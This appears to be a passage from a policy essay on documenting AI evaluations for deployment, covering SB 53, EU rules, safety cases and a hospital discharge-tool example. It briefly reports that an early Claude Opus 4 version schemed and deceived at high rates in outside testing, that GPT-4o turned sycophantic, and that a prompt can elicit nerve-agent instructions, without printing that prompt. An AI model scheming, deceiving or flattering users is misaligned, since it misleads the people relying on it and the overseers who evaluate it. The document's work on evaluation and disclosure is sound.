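California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less detail but makes more of it public. When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, which the law defines by the amount of computing used in training, it must publish a transparency report stating the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require sample outputs or a list of conditions that would invalidate the assessment.

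A developer can meet this duty with a system card, the document in which many AI companies describe how they tested a model. Cards can include far more than the law requires, including unflattering results. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 reports that an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, tested an early version, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised against releasing it. Anthropic worked on the problem and released a later version. Apollo's advice applied to the early version, and the evidence that the released version behaved better came largely from Anthropic's own tests. Readers can see this only because the card states which version Apollo tested.

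| Document | Author | Who can read it | Must it state what would make its claims lapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit report | Sandbox authority | The developer and its assessors; the public only if developer and authority agree | Not in the Commission's draft |
| Model Report | Developer | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | Yes |
| SB 53 transparency report | Developer | Everyone, with some redactions | No |
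| System card | Developer | Everyone | The developer decides |

The Model Report comes closest to a usable handover record, but it covers systemic risks such as large cyberattacks, and SB 53 is mostly about catastrophes. A hospital could not learn from either how often a discharge tool gets a dose wrong. The AI Act addresses buyers more directly by requiring high-risk systems to come with instructions for use, which must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. But only part of the Act applies so far, and it takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

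### Tracing a change to the claims it undermines

A safety case shows explicitly which evidence supports which conclusion, while a long document full of test results may not. Its author starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and gives the evidence for each, along with the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claim. Operators of railways, oil platforms and nuclear plants have used safety cases for decades, and California requires them for self-driving cars.

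Suppose the discharge hospital wants to extend the tool to similar wards while keeping the full check. Its main claim is that no more than 1% of summaries will go out with a medication error. Suppose also that it has done two further studies, in which a pharmacist confirmed that 12 of the 600 pilot drafts were faulty and clinicians caught 90 of 100 planted errors. The main claim then rests on two smaller ones:

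- The tool makes a medication error in about 2% of drafts. This assumes the same model, prompt and record layout, and a similar mix of patients.
- Clinicians catch about 90% of faulty drafts. This assumes a full check against the record, drafts of the same length and style, similar staff, and planted errors that are as hard to spot as real ones.

Together they imply that about 0.2% of summaries go out with an error. If the hospital uses the pessimistic end of each 95% interval (3.5% for faulty drafts and 82% for the catch rate), the figure rises to about 0.6%, so the main claim still holds with some margin.

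Suppose temporary staff replace many of the clinicians. The record lists "similar staff" as an assumption only under the second claim, so the hospital repeats the planted-error exercise but doesn't recheck the 600 drafts. This time clinicians catch 70 of 100 errors. The lower end of the interval for the catch rate falls to 60%, so up to 1.4% of summaries could go out with an error. The main claim has failed, although the tool is as good as before. If the supplier had instead shortened the summaries, both smaller claims would have needed new evidence, because one depends on the prompt and the other on the length of the drafts.

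This tracing works only for assumptions that someone wrote down. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy when GPT-4o became sycophantic, so a safety case built on its existing tests would have contained no claim about sycophancy for the change to undermine. An incident should therefore reopen a safety case even when it contradicts none of the listed assumptions. Tracing also needs information from the supplier. If the supplier won't say what an update changed, the hospital has to treat every assumption about the supplier's software as open. Reynolds would then accept at most a narrower or conditional permission to use it.

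A safety case argues only that one system is acceptable, as Lin and colleagues note. A hospital can't choose between two tools by comparing their safety cases, because each supplier will have picked its own claims and conditions.

### Ten fields

Reynolds proposes that evaluators fill in a "projectibility declaration" before they look at their final test data. (*Projectibility* is Reynolds's word for whether a result can be extended to new cases.) The declaration has thirteen fields, some of them needed only when several studies form a chain. A shorter version with ten would be enough for most pilots, and the discharge hospital might fill it in like this:

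| Field | What the entry should settle | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What later observations could contradict | Clinicians find a medication error in about 2% of drafts |
| Tested configuration | What exactly produced the result | Tool version 3.1, the supplier's March prompt, read-only access to records, a clinician checking every draft |
| Population | Which cases count, by a written rule | Patients leaving two wards, with a count of those whose summaries staff wrote themselves |
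| Conditions | How people used the system | Staff knew that they were in a trial |
| Outcome | What counts as a failure, and who counts it | Medication errors that the checking clinician noticed |
| Period | When the test took place | March to May |
| Known failures | What has gone wrong, with the input that caused it | One invented procedure, with the patient record behind it |
| Untested matters | What a reader might wrongly assume somebody tested | Skimming, other wards, errors that clinicians missed, harm after discharge |
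| Reopening triggers | Which events suspend the claim | New model or prompt, new record layout, lighter review, a patient harmed |
| Owner | Who must act when that happens | The chief pharmacist |

People fill in the claim field badly more often than any other. Reynolds gives the example of a claim that a model's legal capability transfers to practice, which is useless because no observation could contradict it. The law firm's claim was better because it named the tool, the review procedure and the kind of request, and set a defect rate that later memos could exceed.

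Triggers need the same precision. "The supplier's version number changes" is a better trigger than "a significant change", because people can argue about what is significant, and they usually do so when they want to keep using the system. The hospital should also give each claim an expiry date, since staff habits and patients can change without any event that would set off a trigger.

The record should list what wasn't tested, even though the list may look like an admission of weakness, because people tend to read a blank as a pass. Reynolds insists that an inconclusive test isn't evidence that two versions are equivalent or that a system is robust.

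Reynolds also wants the declaration to say who can make each observation the claim depends on. If nobody can see whether a law firm's defective memos reach its clients, the firm isn't ready to test any claim about harm to clients.

### Why the record needs more than averages

A record that gives only an overall score can hide what the next user most needs to know. Reynolds shows this with data from a study by Zhang and colleagues, who added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and measured how the models' scores changed. Across 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the median change in the average score, ignoring direction, was 0.0068 on a scale from 0 to 1, small enough that someone summarizing the results would probably call the scores stable. But the median change per question was 0.0678, about ten times as large.

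The two figures differ because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. If $\delta_i$ is the change in the score on question $i$, the net change $L$ and the item-level change $INS$ (for "item instability") are

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta_i \qquad INS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\delta_i|$$

Averaged over all the questions, the gains are $(INS + L)/2$ and the losses are $(INS - L)/2$. For a model with exactly these two values and a slightly improved average, the gains are 0.037 and the losses are 0.031. Someone whose work resembles the questions that got worse would see a decline that the average doesn't show.

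Part of that movement may be chance, and the same may be true of differences the hospital finds between two versions of its tool. The record should therefore include repeated answers to the same question under the same conditions. The 32 combinations also share questions and involve related models, so the results describe one dataset and can't establish a general rule.

The record should also include the loss on each item, because item-level change won't reveal a failure that persists across versions. Reynolds simulated a benchmark in which the worst tenth of the questions had an expected loss of 0.80, where 1 is the worst possible, both before and after an alteration. The estimated deterioration in the tenth that worsened most was 0.0013, while the estimated loss in the worst tenth was 0.7911. If the discharge tool always omits insulin pumps from its summaries, comparing versions will show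 no change on insulin pumps.

For each test case, the record should keep the input, the output, the score, the scorer's reasons, and the model version and settings. The reasons matter because a bare "fail" could mean that the model lacked the ability, that its instructions conflicted, or that two graders would have disagreed. Testers should rerun the worst cases before reporting them, because the worst results in any noisy test are partly bad luck and the original scores exaggerate how bad they are.

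### The hospital's completed record

At the end of its pilot, before any of the further studies, the discharge hospital could sort its findings like this:

| Claim | Status | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| The tool can invent a procedure | Carried over | Staff reproduced the case; the warning stays in place after an update until enough clean drafts justify removing it |
| Clinicians on the two wards will find a medication error in about 2% of drafts | Carried over with conditions | Same version, similar patients and a full check of every draft |
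| The rate on other wards can be calculated from the pilot | Carried over with conditions | Staff reweight by type of stay, then confirm the figure with a shadow run |
| Few summaries go out with an error after a full check | Not carried over | Nobody counted the errors that clinicians missed |
| A skim is enough | Not carried over | Nobody skimmed during the pilot |
| The summaries don't harm patients | Not carried over | Nobody followed the patients up |
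| The next version will be as accurate | Not carried over | The version doesn't exist yet, but the hospital can reuse the 600 patient records to test it |

"Not carried over" means that the pilot doesn't adequately support the claim, though the claim may still be true. Clinicians may well miss very few errors, and the next version may be better. The last column shows what evidence is missing. For instance, planting 100 errors would address the fourth row, and calling 150 family doctors would make a start on the sixth.

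The hospital shouldn't turn the table into a score. Readers would take "three claims out of seven" to mean a mediocre tool, when the result depends mostly on which claims the hospital chose to list. Reynolds objects to any such overall rating because it repeats the mistake of averaging. A manager who wants to introduce skimming needs a favourable entry in the fifth row, and no number of favourable entries in other rows can replace it.

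The two conditional rows are enough for the hospital to decide what to do next. It can start a shadow run now on wards with similar patients and, if the results are good, let clinicians there use the tool with a full check.

### Who supplies what

No single party knows everything the record should contain. The developer of a language model knows which version it tested, how it scored the answers and which failures it found. It doesn't know what a particular hospital's records look like or how carefully its clinicians read. The hospital knows those things but can't inspect the model. Often, a supplier between the two wrote the prompt and built the product.

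Reynolds divides the work between the developer and the deployer. The developer should identify the model version and its relation to earlier ones, describe its tests in enough detail for others to interpret them, report known failures, and say which changes to the product would invalidate the results. It should also notify customers when it makes such a change. The deployer should define the cases it has, sample them from its own logs, prepare reference answers, observe its reviewers, and record whether errors reach the people they could harm. It should then report its findings to the developer, which needs to know about failures that its own tests didn't include. A developer that can't foresee a hospital's circumstances must make a narrower claim, and a lack of testing in hospitals doesn't make its benchmark evidence about them.

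A supplier that builds on someone else's model has both sets of duties. The hospital relies on it for information about the tool, and the model's developer relies on it to learn how the model fails in medical work.

Regulators can do three things that neither developers nor buyers can do alone. They can require a common format so that buyers can compare records, read material that developers won't show their customers, and pass on what one authority has learned. Under the Commission's draft, an authority that supervised a system in a sandbox would have to give further information, on request, to the authorities that police products on sale. But regulators can't supply the local evidence, so a hospital shouldn't treat a regulator's acceptance of a system as showing that it works on the hospital's own wards.

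Each organisation also has to divide the work internally. The EU's Code distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing how the company manages risk, owning the risk, supporting and monitoring those who own it, and assuring the board that the arrangements are adequate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains these responsibilities and turns them into a checklist. The Code expects the executives who run research or products to own the risks their work creates, and an executive who doesn't run those activities to do the monitoring.

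The hospital could apply the same separation on a small scale. The director who wants the time savings can be responsible for using the tool safely, but the pharmacist who audits the summaries shouldn't report to that director. The owner named in the record also needs the authority to put a ward back on full review without waiting for a committee. If a claim has no owner because nobody can check it, Reynolds counts that as a defect in the argument itself.

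### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

Small developers and busy hospitals may lack the resources for all this. Experience with sandboxes gives that worry some support. According to a World Bank study of financial technology, cited by the European Parliamentary Research Service, extra administration and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits. But a record can also save work. When the temporary staff arrived, the safety case required the hospital to repeat only the planted-error exercise, which takes about 25 hours of checking, so it did not have to spend 150 hours rechecking 600 drafts.

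Companies that face several sets of rules can often write one document for all of them. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, combines requirements from the EU's Code and SB 53. It includes sections on what a model report contains and when to update it. The effort should also match the stakes, so ten short entries are plenty for a tool that suggests meeting times.

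Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle, because the prompt is part of the tested configuration and may be the main thing that distinguishes a supplier's product. The hospital may not need to read it. With a digital fingerprint of the prompt, like the one for a model's weights, the hospital would know when to retest, though not how much, without seeing the text. If somebody does have to read the secret information, the supplier can give access to an independent auditor, or to a regulator that is bound to confidentiality. Signatories of the Code give the AI Office their full Model Reports and may remove commercially sensitive details from what they publish. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets if they describe what kind of information they removed and why. A supplier may still keep something secret from everyone, but any claim that depends on it should then be treated as unresolved,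 so that the hospital's patients don't bear the risk.

Some findings are dangerous to publish whoever owns them. For example, a prompt that reliably makes a model explain how to produce a nerve agent belongs among the model's known failures, but anyone who read the entry could use it. Customers should therefore get a version of the entry without the prompt. It can state that a failure of this type exists, how serious it is, which model versions it affects and whether the developer has fixed it. Only the developer and a few evaluators or officials who need the prompt should have it. Customers then can't check for themselves whether an update has fixed the problem, so someone who holds the prompt and doesn't work for the developer should run it again after each update and publish the result.

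The hardest objection to answer is that people will fill in the fields without thinking. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its recently completed safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had treated it as paperwork, because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. About 40% of the hazards listed in the safety case were still marked as open when the contractor handed it over. The format did make these gaps visible, but nobody with the power to act on them did so.

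A completed form can mislead outsiders too. American companies must report crashes that involve automated driving, and Lin and colleagues note that these reports can be incomplete, unverified or duplicated. If people use them to rank companies, a company that reports carefully may look more dangerous than one that doesn't. Similarly, a hospital that lists nine known failures could look worse than one that lists none.

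Some habits make this less likely, though better wording won't prevent it. Reynolds wants every entry to give a value, a rule for choosing cases or a named document. "A clinician checks every draft against the record" would be acceptable, but "appropriate human oversight" wouldn't. Regulators and buyers can ask questions when the list of failures is empty. The hospital can also test the record as it tests the tool. It could give the record to a pharmacist who had no part in the pilot, describe an invented update, and ask which claims are now open and who has to be told. If the pharmacist can't answer within an hour or so, the hospital should fix the record before the supplier sends a real update.
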